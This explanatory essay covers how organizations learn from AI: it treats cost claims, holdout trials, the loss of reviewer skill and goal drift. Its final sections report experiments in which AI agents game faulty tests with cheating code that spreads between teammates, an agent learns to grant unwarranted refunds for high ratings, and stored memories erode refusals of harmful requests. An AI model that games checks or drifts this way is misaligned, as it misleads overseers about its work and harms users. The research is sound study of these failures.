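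In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again but kept the assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Many commentators took the change as proof that the assistant had failed, which overstated the case.

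"Superstition" fits this case less well than it fits Zillow's expansion. An assistant that answers millions of chats clearly does some work that people would otherwise do, so Klarna was probably right that it lowered costs. Siemiatkowski described the mistake as judging the change mainly by cost, which a company can do even when it measures its costs accurately. The claims about speed and equal quality are more doubtful because they rest on a comparison that may have mixed easy requests with hard ones.

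### Do 95 percent of AI projects return nothing?

Companies can also draw superstitious lessons from other companies' failures. In the summer of 2025, newspapers and investors widely repeated that 95 percent of corporate AI projects earn nothing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects.

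The number is narrower than the headlines suggested because it covers only AI tools built for a specific task. The report found that 60 percent of organizations had evaluated such a tool, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect. The other 95 percent include the 40 percent that never evaluated one. Of the organizations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded by this standard. General chatbots did much better, with about 40 percent of organizations reporting that they had deployed them.

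"No return" is also too strong, because the researchers relied on what people told them about results, not on company accounts. If managers can't tell whether AI is helping, their reports of no benefit are no more reliable than their enthusiasm. The short observation period adds to the problem, because people use a new routine clumsily at first. The report supports a more modest claim, that in early 2025 few of the organizations it reached could point to a clear financial gain from a specialized AI tool. Many companies have since bought much better tools.

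### Holdouts and staggered rollouts

A company can avoid most of these mistakes by keeping a holdout group, a randomly chosen set of people, branches or customers that continues without AI. A boom or a new bonus should affect both groups about equally, so the difference between them estimates what AI contributes. In a staggered rollout, every unit eventually gets the agents, but in random order, and the units still waiting serve as the comparison.

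The price depends heavily on what the company measures. Take a chain of 40 branches that wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, at the usual 5 percent level of significance. Agents would either raise the share of targets met from 90 to 95 percent or raise sales by 5 percent, and sales vary randomly by about 10 percent (one standard deviation) from branch to branch and quarter to quarter. If each quarter in each branch counts as a separate observation, the test requires:

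| Measure | Branches without agents | Length of test | Total quarters without agents, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target met or missed | 20 | 22 quarters | 440 |
| Sales | 20 | 4 quarters | 80 |
| Sales | 4 | 9 quarters | 36 |

If agents are worth $10,000 per branch per quarter, the one-year test costs the chain $800,000 in lost benefits. The test with four branches costs $360,000 but takes more than two years, by which time the chain will probably be using different agents. If the agents do harm, the holdout saves money instead. A test is worth paying for only if its result could change what the chain does.

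Companies can run large randomized trials. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes one with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which found an average gain of 26 percent, mostly among junior developers. But METR's second trial shows that keeping a comparison group without AI gets harder as people come to depend on AI, because they avoid that group or bring it only their easiest work. Assigning whole teams to work with or without AI would stop people from choosing which tasks to do without it, though some might still refuse to take part or secretly use AI.

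A company that has already let everyone choose whether to use AI can still make a rough comparison. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) did this at Microsoft in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, after the company offered its engineers two coding agents in early 2026.

1. They took engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5, and sorted a sample of those who never used one into ten groups.
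2. They used 15 months of earlier data to find the combination of those groups that best tracked the adopters' output, measured in pull requests (finished code changes that the team accepts).
3. They projected that combination forward for 115 days, as an estimate of what the adopters would have done without agents.

The adopters completed 24 percent more pull requests than projected, with an uncertainty range of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. As a check, the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no effect. That makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead, but people may still have taken up the agents just as they started a busy project. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents, and they acknowledge that counting pull requests rewards small changes and may miss a loss of quality.

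Random assignment would have removed the doubt about whether adopters already differed from non-adopters. Microsoft gave access to one of the agents division by division, and it could have drawn lots for the order with little trouble beyond inconveniencing managers who wanted to go first. A staggered rollout is usually easier to defend to staff than a holdout group, because everyone eventually gets the tools. But the comparison ends when the last unit starts. If agents help at first and do harm in their second year, the company will find out only if some units have waited that long.

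## Do people keep the skill to correct AI agents?

Agents could help a company in their first year and harm it later if the people who check their work get worse at checking. Suppose agents make mistakes in 2 percent of cases and human reviewers catch 90 percent of those mistakes, so 0.2 percent of cases go out wrong. A new version of the agents makes mistakes in only 1 percent of cases, but the reviewers, who now do little of the work themselves, catch only half of them, so 0.5 percent of cases go out wrong. Customers now receive two and a half times as many mistakes, even though the agents make half as many.

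The company's records may give the opposite impression. In every 1,000 cases, the reviewers used to catch 18 mistakes and miss 2, and now they catch 5 and miss 5. A manager who counts only the mistakes that reviewers catch will see a drop from 18 to 5 and overestimate how much the agents have improved. The reviewers would have to catch at least 80 percent of the new agents' mistakes to leave customers no worse off than before.

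### Why reviewers might get worse

One reason people can lose the skill to correct AI agents is learning substitution, in which a fast learner leaves slower ones without practice. Levinthal and March consider this division of labor sensible when it is adopted. The harm appears later, because skills decay slowly.

When an agent reads a new tax rule and updates its procedure within minutes, an accountant has little reason to study the rule. A year later, the accountant is reviewing returns under a rule that only the agent has applied.

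People's corrections can also substitute for fixing the source of an error, as with the clerks who smoothed over customers' complaints. Reviewers who correct a date that an agent always gets wrong should therefore also report the error, so that somebody repairs the agent.

### Pressure for output

Companies may also cut the time reviewers need to stay in practice. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) examines two programs in a division of an American carmaker that made electronic components. One program cut the average manufacturing time from about 15 days to less than one. The other was supposed to speed up product development but missed most of its goals. The engineers liked its methods, but still had to meet their launch dates and had no time to learn the new software or document their designs for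 reuse.

A team that falls behind its target can work harder or improve the way it works. Working harder raises output at once, while improvement takes time away from production and raises output later. So the team skips training and maintenance, more things go wrong, and it falls behind again with less time to spare. Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap. A reviewer who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on practice could review 11 percent more cases by giving it up. The gain would appear in that week's figures, but the loss of skill might take a year to show.

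Managers often make the trap worse by blaming the workers and putting pressure on them. The workers quietly drop improvement work, and output rises. The managers take the rise as proof that the workers had been slacking, which is a case of superstitious learning. One project manager in the study had to call the boss every hour about a late part. The team was already working around the clock, and the calls only took up time, but when the team soon solved the problem, the boss became more convinced that pressure works.

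The two programs came from one company, and the researchers picked them because one was a clear success and the other a clear failure. The study therefore shows how the trap works but not how common it is. With agents, the trap could begin after an expensive mistake gets past the reviewers. A manager might tell the reviewers to be more careful when they need time to do some of the work themselves.

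### Where the next experts come from

Experienced reviewers eventually retire, and their successors have to learn the work somehow. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, modeled what happens to a firm's supply of experts when AI takes over the tasks on which beginners used to learn. The model builds on an earlier one by Caosun and Aral, in which a worker's skill changes each year by

κ × [(1 − u) − S]

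Here S is the worker's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, u is how intensively the worker uses AI, and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Skill eventually settles at 1 − u. In Caosun and Aral's example, a manager who looks about three years ahead sets u at 0.26, so the worker's skill settles at about 0.74. A worker who looks ten years ahead would set u at 0.14, and their skill would settle at 0.86.

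Catrinescu extends this to a firm where juniors do documented work that AI handles well and seniors do work that requires judgment. Juniors become seniors only through unassisted practice on work that AI does not yet cover. This practice becomes scarcer as juniors delegate more and as AI suppliers extend what their models can do. In the main scenario, the firm trains new seniors in 2035 at 36 percent of its 2022 rate. Nearly all of that drop comes from delegation, since the rate would be 98 percent if juniors used no AI.

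The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Scenario | Wage bill in 2035, compared with 2022 | Training of new seniors in 2035, as share of 2022 rate | Output lost in 2035 | Output lost in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | −21% | 36% | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| AI is less productive | −15% | 52% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Managers look ten years ahead | −17% | 48% | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| Firm trains its AI on its experts' corrections | −21% | 31% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
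| AI is more productive | −34% | 11% | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Heavy delegation works better, as with agents | −40% | 0% | 6.5% | 26.4% |
| Management requires AI use of at least 0.9 | −18% | 10% | 8.4% | 23.0% |

"Output lost" is judgment work that the firm has too few seniors to do properly. In this model, better AI increases the loss if it leads juniors to delegate more, and reduces it if the AI takes over work that used to need seniors.

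Ordinary accounts barely show the problem. In the main scenario, a team that started with 10 seniors and 14 juniors saves about €367,000 a year by 2035, while the lost output costs it about €26,000. But the accounts don't record that the team has 41 percent less senior capacity for work that AI can't do, or that turning an average junior into a senior would take nine years instead of five. Output figures don't reveal the problem either, because AI raises output at first whether or not people are still learning.

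A manager may also foresee the loss and accept it. At the 33 percent annual discount rate that Catrinescu assigns to managers, a euro lost ten years from now counts for about 4 cents today, compared with about 37 cents at the worker's rate of 10 percent.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a related error called capability masking. Managers see plausible work from AI and assume that the company still has the ability to produce it, so they hire fewer beginners and stop paying for the mentoring and review that maintain that ability.

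Catrinescu's figures are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how fast suppliers' AI takes over judgment work or how much of a firm's work is too specific for it to learn. The model also assumes that people learn nothing while using AI, which probably overstates the loss, and that existing seniors never lose any skill, which understates it. In the model, firms need 17 to 31 percent fewer seniors by mid-2026, but payroll data show that employment of experienced staff in the affected occupations was flat or rising. Catrinescu attributes the difference to growing demand and to firms keeping staff they don't strictly need.

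The data fit the concern about losing this skill better for beginners. In June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. IBM, however, said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff.

### Repairs that need the missing experts

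A shortage of experts matters more if the AI needs experts to keep it working. In *Fading Memories*, Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue that machine learning can speed up the loss of an organization's knowledge. Traditional software applies written rules, so it preserves what people knew when they wrote the rules. A machine-learning model relies on past data and fits the present less well as conditions change, so people have to keep repairing it.

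The University of Passau's *The AI knowledge trap* describes the cycle, with quality control in a factory as an example:

1. The system inspects the products. Employees use their own expertise less, forget it or leave, and new employees never fully acquire it.
2. Conditions change, and the system's predictions get worse.
3. Somebody has to find new training data, check which measurements still matter and judge which predictions are wrong. This takes the expertise that the company has been losing.
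4. The repaired system is worse than it could have been. Employees who learn from its decisions pick up its mistakes and have less to contribute to the next repair.

The last step makes a gradual loss self-reinforcing. But this is a theory without new data, and a repair might also refresh people's knowledge if they have to work out for themselves why the system failed. A company whose agents run on a supplier's language model can leave part of the repair to the supplier, but it still has to correct its own agents' notes, skill files and tests.

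### Doctors working without AI

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Catrinescu recounts a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers. Some were done in the three months before the centers began using AI to spot growths, and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

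The study had no comparison group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients differed between the two periods in ways that affect detection, that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that two other measures of detection did not clearly fall.

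A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
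|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Adjusted for differences between patients, their results afterward were about the same as before, so AI had neither taught them much nor made them worse. However, the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. Its margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent among the experienced doctors, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

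The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would help doctors who give up AI, but a company's reviewers are more like the Polish doctors, because they work with agents every day and have to notice when one goes wrong.

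Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. But over three years, doctors may improve for many reasons other than AI.

### What beginners learn with AI

Experiments with learners more often find harm, and the design of the tool seems to matter a lot. Catrinescu describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students. Students with unrestricted AI did 48 percent better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. Other students used the same model, but it was instructed to withhold solutions and prompt them to work things out. They did 127 percent better in practice than students without AI, and no worse on the exam.

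The harm can appear within a single session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people, half of whom had AI help that the researchers then took away. This half solved 76 percent of the last three problems, compared with 89 percent for those who never had help, and skipped more problems. One session is too short for people to lose their reading skills, so the cause was probably effort or habit.

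*Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice software engineers worked with or without AI. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. Engineers need to be able to read and debug code to check an agent's work.

Practice at checking claims with AI may not help either. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes a study in which people checked claims over several weeks. AI made them more accurate while they used it, but their accuracy before they received help in each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims just after they had used AI declined from week to week.

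In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solving logic puzzles used AI more when requests cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone. Some may have asked because they were already struggling.

AI can teach people when it gives them something to reason about. In an experiment cited in *Epistemic Transfer*, people recommended physical exercises with advice from AI. Those who got explanations contrasting the AI's choice with an alternative later did better on their own than those whose explanations covered only the AI's choice. In the network puzzle described earlier, people who copied a machine's method could explain it and passed it on long after the machine was gone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that hold back answers can prevent loss of skill, but that earlier studies had not shown people ending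 up ahead of those who learned without AI.

### When lost skills are no loss

The skill of checking an agent's work may become as unnecessary as typesetting is for most companies today. In the opening example, 0.2 percent of cases originally went out wrong even with good reviewers. Once agents err less often than that, the company sends out fewer wrong cases with no reviewers than it originally did with good ones.

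People can even perform worse than the AI they work with. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 74 percent without AI and 76 percent with access to GPT-4, now an old model, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The paper also describes an AI system that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, without a specialist checking its results, and met accuracy targets set in advance. If doctors lose the ability to do such a task, the loss may not matter as long as the system keeps working.

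That condition is hard to meet when circumstances change. Suppose agents err in 0.1 percent of cases for eleven months, then a change in the law raises the rate to 5 percent for a month until someone fixes the agents. Without reviewers, an average of 0.51 percent of cases would go out wrong over the year, more than twice the original rate. Reviewers who still catch 90 percent of mistakes would cut that to 0.05 percent, but they would have almost nothing to do for most of the year.

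Somebody also has to notice the change. Sánchez cites a system used in a hospital to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested it and found that it scored 0.63 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Routine use had not revealed the problem.

A company can safely let its people lose a skill when agents' mistakes are rare and do little harm, when software or outside results quickly reveal them, and when someone else can repair the agents. Spreadsheet arithmetic meets these conditions, but judging whether an unusual customer will repay a loan doesn't, because the company may not learn for years whether the judgment was right.

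Catrinescu doubts that suppliers can always do the repairs. Engineers who still drew by hand wrote the first programs for computer-aided design, whereas language models learn from people who may stop practicing because of the models. Programmers posted more than 200,000 new questions a month on the website Stack Overflow at its peak in 2014, and about 1,400 in July 2026, although the decline began before language models. Catrinescu accepts that models can generate their own practice where answers are easy to check. The worry therefore applies mainly to judgments whose results come slowly and are hard to interpret.

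Staff will probably learn new skills, such as dividing up work for agents and recognizing their typical failures, but they can learn from an agent's failure only if they find out about it. When a senior employee signs off on all of an agent's work and takes the blame for its mistakes, junior staff don't learn from those mistakes as the senior employee does.

### Practice and tests without AI

The obvious remedy is to have people do some of the work without agents. In Catrinescu's model, the firm can give juniors a fifth of the tasks that AI doesn't cover and have them work alone. It then trains seniors at 59 percent of the 2022 rate instead of 36 percent, and the number of seniors stays within 2 percent of what the firm needs through 2050. Because juniors do this work less well, the firm loses 4.1 percent of its output in 2035, compared with 1.5 percent without the change. By 2050 it loses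 4.7 percent instead of 9.1 percent, but a manager who looks only three years ahead would reject the plan.

A less expensive method is to have people attempt a task before they see the agent's answer. This takes time but doesn't lower quality, because the customer still gets the agent's version where that is better. It also keeps reviewers from copying the agent's judgment. The method works less well on tasks where the agent is unreliable, because the agent's answer is then a poor check on the person's. For those tasks, people could study detailed accounts of past failures, which software companies publish in large numbers. A firm would have to write its own accounts of failures involving its particular customers or old computer systems, because nobody publishes those.

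To find out whether people are keeping their skills, a company has to test them without AI. Catrinescu and Sánchez both recommend this, because good results from people and AI together are weak evidence of what the people can do alone. A company could also plant known mistakes in the work that reviewers check. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50, the true catch rate is probably within about 8 percentage points of 90 percent. Without planted mistakes, a company whose agents err in 1 percent of cases would need about 5,000 cases to get 50 mistakes, and somebody would have to recheck every case to find the mistakes the reviewer missed.

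Testing how well reviewers work alone and whether they catch planted mistakes would help a company choose a remedy. Catrinescu cites five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues with 3,132 people, who answered questions chosen so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI and 1 percent of the time with it. In the experiments that didn't pay for accuracy, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it, and far more confident. Paying for correct answers improved accuracy, so part of the problem was that people had stopped using judgment they still had. Reviewers who do well alone but miss planted mistakes probably have the same problem, and more training would do little for them. They may need fewer cases per day, or a reward for finding mistakes. Reviewers who do badly on both tests need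 practice.

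## Do organizations drift toward what their checks reward?

Reviewers who can no longer judge an agent's work themselves must rely on another check, such as an automated test or a customer's rating. A check measures only part of what a company wants, so the people and agents who work under it may start working to satisfy the check instead. Suppose a support team has to keep its calls short. It can solve problems faster or hang up sooner, and if hanging up is easier, the company may drift from helping customers to ending calls. This goal drift can happen without anyone deciding on it.

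A company can also drift by lowering its target. If it lowers the target slightly after each bad result, it can end up accepting results it would once have treated as an emergency.

### When the measure replaces the purpose

Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explained how this drift happens in a bureaucracy. A large office works reliably only if its officials follow the rules, so it teaches them to value doing so and rewards them with pensions and promotion by seniority. Over time the officials come to value the rules for their own sake. They then follow the rules even in unforeseen cases where doing so defeats the rules' purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. The extreme case is the "bureaucratic virtuoso", who never forgets a rule and therefore can't help many clients.

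Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The expedition sailed under the American flag to a region that Americans had explored and claimed, but the naturalization bureau ruled that Balchen had been out of the country. The rule was presumably meant to ensure that new citizens had real ties to the United States, which Balchen plainly had.

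Money can have a similar effect without any attachment to rules. The 1995 update of Kerr (1975) describes competency hearings in Broward County, Florida, where court-appointed experts examined elderly or disabled people. Psychiatrists earned $325 if they found the person incapacitated and $125 if they found the person competent. The court presumably wanted accurate findings, but it paid more for a finding of incapacity. The fees alone don't show that the money influenced any psychiatrist's findings.

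In a simulation, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) found that rewarding every goal, the obvious remedy, can stop improvement altogether (*Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*). Their simulated firm has 24 yes-or-no choices and one to eight goals that are unrelated on average. It tries one change at a time and keeps it only if it harms none of the goals.

In the simplest version, where the choices don't affect one another, a change is equally likely to help or harm each goal. With G goals, it therefore has a (1/2)^G chance of harming none of them, which is 1 in 2 for one goal and 1 in 256 for eight. A firm with eight goals has a 91 percent chance of finding no acceptable change among its 24 choices. On a scale where random choices earn 0.5, the firm's expected final performance is

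1/2 + (1/3) × (1/2)^G

This comes to 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.50 for eight, very close to the simulated results.

Ethiraj and Levinthal found that a firm with eight goals did better on average if it pursued one and ignored the other seven. In the simple version of their model, the chosen goal rises from 0.50 to 0.67 while the average over all eight rises only to 0.52, so the whole gain comes from the chosen goal. The neglected goals change little if they are unrelated to the chosen one, but they get worse if they conflict with it.

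Where goals conflict, changing the goal from time to time works better. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu, for example, concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, then on costs, then on expansion abroad. In the simulation, overall performance fell sharply at the first change because the firm gave up some of its earlier gains. Very frequent changes left too little time to improve anything. Giving each department its own goals also worked, and it worked best of all when there were eight.

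These results assume that managers can't weigh goals against each other. An AI agent can easily add up eight weighted scores, so it has less need for a single goal. But somebody has to choose the weights, and an agent can pursue a badly weighted score as faithfully as a bad single measure.

### When the target follows the results

Levitt and March distinguish two ways in which targets change. An organization can redefine what it measures, for instance by changing its accounting rules, or it can keep the measure and move the level it aims for. A simple version of the second process is

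new target = old target + a × (performance − old target)

Here a is a fraction that determines how fast the target follows results. Suppose performance and target both start at 100, performance then falls by 2 points a period, and a is 0.5:

| Period | Performance | Current target | Shortfall from current target | Shortfall from original target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 96 | 99 | 3 | 4 |
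| 5 | 90 | 93.9 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 80 | 84.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 64.0 | 4.0 | 40 |

The shortfall settles at 4 points because the target then falls by half of that, 2 points, each period, which is as fast as performance falls. In general, the shortfall settles at the fall in performance per period divided by a. If a were 0.1, it would settle at 20 points, and managers would be much more likely to notice.

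The firm misses its target in every period, but the shortfall soon stops growing, so it looks like a minor problem that isn't getting worse. Random variation can hide even this shortfall. If results also vary from period to period with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the firm will meet its current target about 36 percent of the time, but by period 20 it would almost never meet its original one.

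Comparing results with competitors doesn't necessarily help. A firm that sets its target at the industry average will still consider itself successful in a declining industry if it declines a little more slowly than average.

There is some evidence that organizations set targets roughly this way. *Aspiration Level Adaptation* (Lant, 1992) tested the rule on groups acting as management teams of simulated firms. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* later found that a real company's targets also depended on the previous target and the gap between target and results.

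Moving a target can be sensible. When a market shrinks permanently, a firm that keeps its old target will treat every method as a failure. But a firm that moves its target may forget where it started, which it can avoid by reporting the original target next to the current one. The same risk applies to AI agents, because companies can easily automate moving targets. If software raises an alarm only when an agent's error rate jumps well above its recent average, a slow rise in errors will never set it off.

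### Agents that see a cheat pass

Experiments with AI agents have mostly studied the measure rather than the target. The largest set is in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent is one working session of a model, counted once per round if it lasted several rounds. About 80 percent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

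Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. Its instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task properly. An agent could be honest and either submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test required.

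Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labeled it accepted or rejected. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Even without an example to copy, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system labels code "accepted" if it passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when they read that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and did not read it. The sentence only described the check, and the instructions still included the rule against cheating.

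Vaid also changed one feature of the shared file or team chat at a time:

| Change | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| Remove the sentence about how acceptance works | 96% | 81% |
| Remove the accepted and rejected labels | 96% | 88% |
| Add an honest agent's note to the file, explaining why it stopped | 96% | 93% |
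| Add an honest agent's warning to the team chat, with the cheat unlabeled | 64% | 21% |

Warnings worked best before agents saw that the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the shared file didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 percent when it showed that it had. A second warning reduced cheating much further when the file didn't show the outcome. In that condition, with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

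Catching cheats didn't always stop other agents from cheating either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 also cheated. A company that looked only at the reviewer's record would think its check was working almost perfectly.

### Where the cheating did not spread

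The effect varied widely between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model tested, and how models rank on cheating may depend on the setting. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

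The headline numbers also overstate how far the habit carried over. When agents started a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70 percent of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so the notes passed on little or none of the habit.

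Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents stayed honest, and no code was labeled as accepted. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, while the others cheated 2 percent of the time.

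None of the 3,055 agents given the other problem cheated. Each agent worked on only one problem, so these were different agents, in networks where the planted cheater had no effect. The evidence that cheating spread through the networks therefore comes from a single programming problem. Some of that spread may not have been copying. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none who saw an empty file. An agent that sees everyone else fail may conclude that honest work won't pass.

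All 17 experiments used programming tasks with a deliberately wrong test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Vaid leaves open how often a first cheat arises among agents that companies use. Vaid cites a 2026 case study in which Paglieri and colleagues looked at agents doing autonomous research. Some of these agents reported a cheat to the group but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading.

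### The agent that learned to give refunds

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that remembered the results of their own work, whereas the agents in Vaid's experiments mostly saw what happened to someone else's. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test requests. Its behavior was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse.

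The logs contain a likely explanation. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This differs from a lesson drawn from luck, because the rating probably reflected the customer's real satisfaction. The agent learned to do what earned high ratings, which was not what the company wanted. This was a single run with ten test requests at a time, so it shows that one rewarded exception can change an agent's conduct, but not how often this happens.

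Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a stored history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, an agent that had learned to reassure patients told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. When given these histories, seven models chose actions that harmed the user or the company in an average of 71.8 percent of cases, compared with none when they had no memory. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves lowered the rate to 51.4 percent.

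Agents in these experiments sometimes drifted without a misleading reward. After a coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, although nobody had rewarded it for accepting such requests. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents generally rely too heavily on past experience.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, separated the effect of feedback from that of memory. They gave nine models a stock of stored notes, some correct and some subtly misleading, and tested them over three rounds. The models either answered requests for advice or carried out office tasks with tools. After each round the system stored the model's response. In half the runs it also stored a reaction from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticized careful answers. The models' responses were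 unsafe this often:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Office tasks, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Office tasks, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

By the third round, biased feedback had added about 10 percentage points on advice and 6 on office tasks. These figures are averages of the nine models' results, and they differ slightly from some of the averages in the paper's text.

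The rise from round to round is harder to interpret. Two models did worse in later rounds of the office tasks even without memory, so the later tasks were probably harder. Both did about as badly without memory as with it. Memory did more harm on the advice questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 27 percent of the time in the first round without memory and 67 percent with it.

The high starting rates are weak evidence about ordinary agents, because the researchers had filled the tested agents' memories with misleading notes. Real customers also don't consistently reward the wrong thing, though many would prefer a refund to a correct refusal.

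Letting the models repair their memory helped more than safety instructions did. Under biased feedback, Gemini's rate of unsafe advice in the third round was 30 percent when it could correct stored notes and look up facts, compared with 80 percent when it couldn't. The rate had been 19 percent in the first round, so the feedback may still have been making its advice less safe even with these tools.

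### Learning or imitation?

Vaid's agents may only have been imitating, since they often had a working cheat in front of them and language models readily follow examples in their input. An agent that copies a teammate's trick has not necessarily learned anything about its organization. But the organization can still learn partly through imitation, which Levitt and March count among the ways routines spread. In their account, an organization learns when results change what it does and the change remains after the people involved leave.

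Results did affect how Vaid's agents behaved. They were much more likely to copy the same cheat if the shared file labeled it accepted than if the file labeled it rejected, reported a reversal or gave no label. The sentence about acceptance also led many agents to cheat when they had no example to copy. Their written reasoning often mentioned the acceptance, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the real causes of its behavior.

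Imitation still explains much of the cheating. In one experiment, most agents copied a cheat labeled rejected, which they would have had little reason to do if they were learning only from results. In another, all 84 agents copied a cheat attributed to a teammate, but only 72 of 84 copied the same code when it was labeled as their own earlier attempt. Agents that learned mainly from their own experience should have trusted their own success at least as much. The copying wasn't literal in the first experiment, though, since every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

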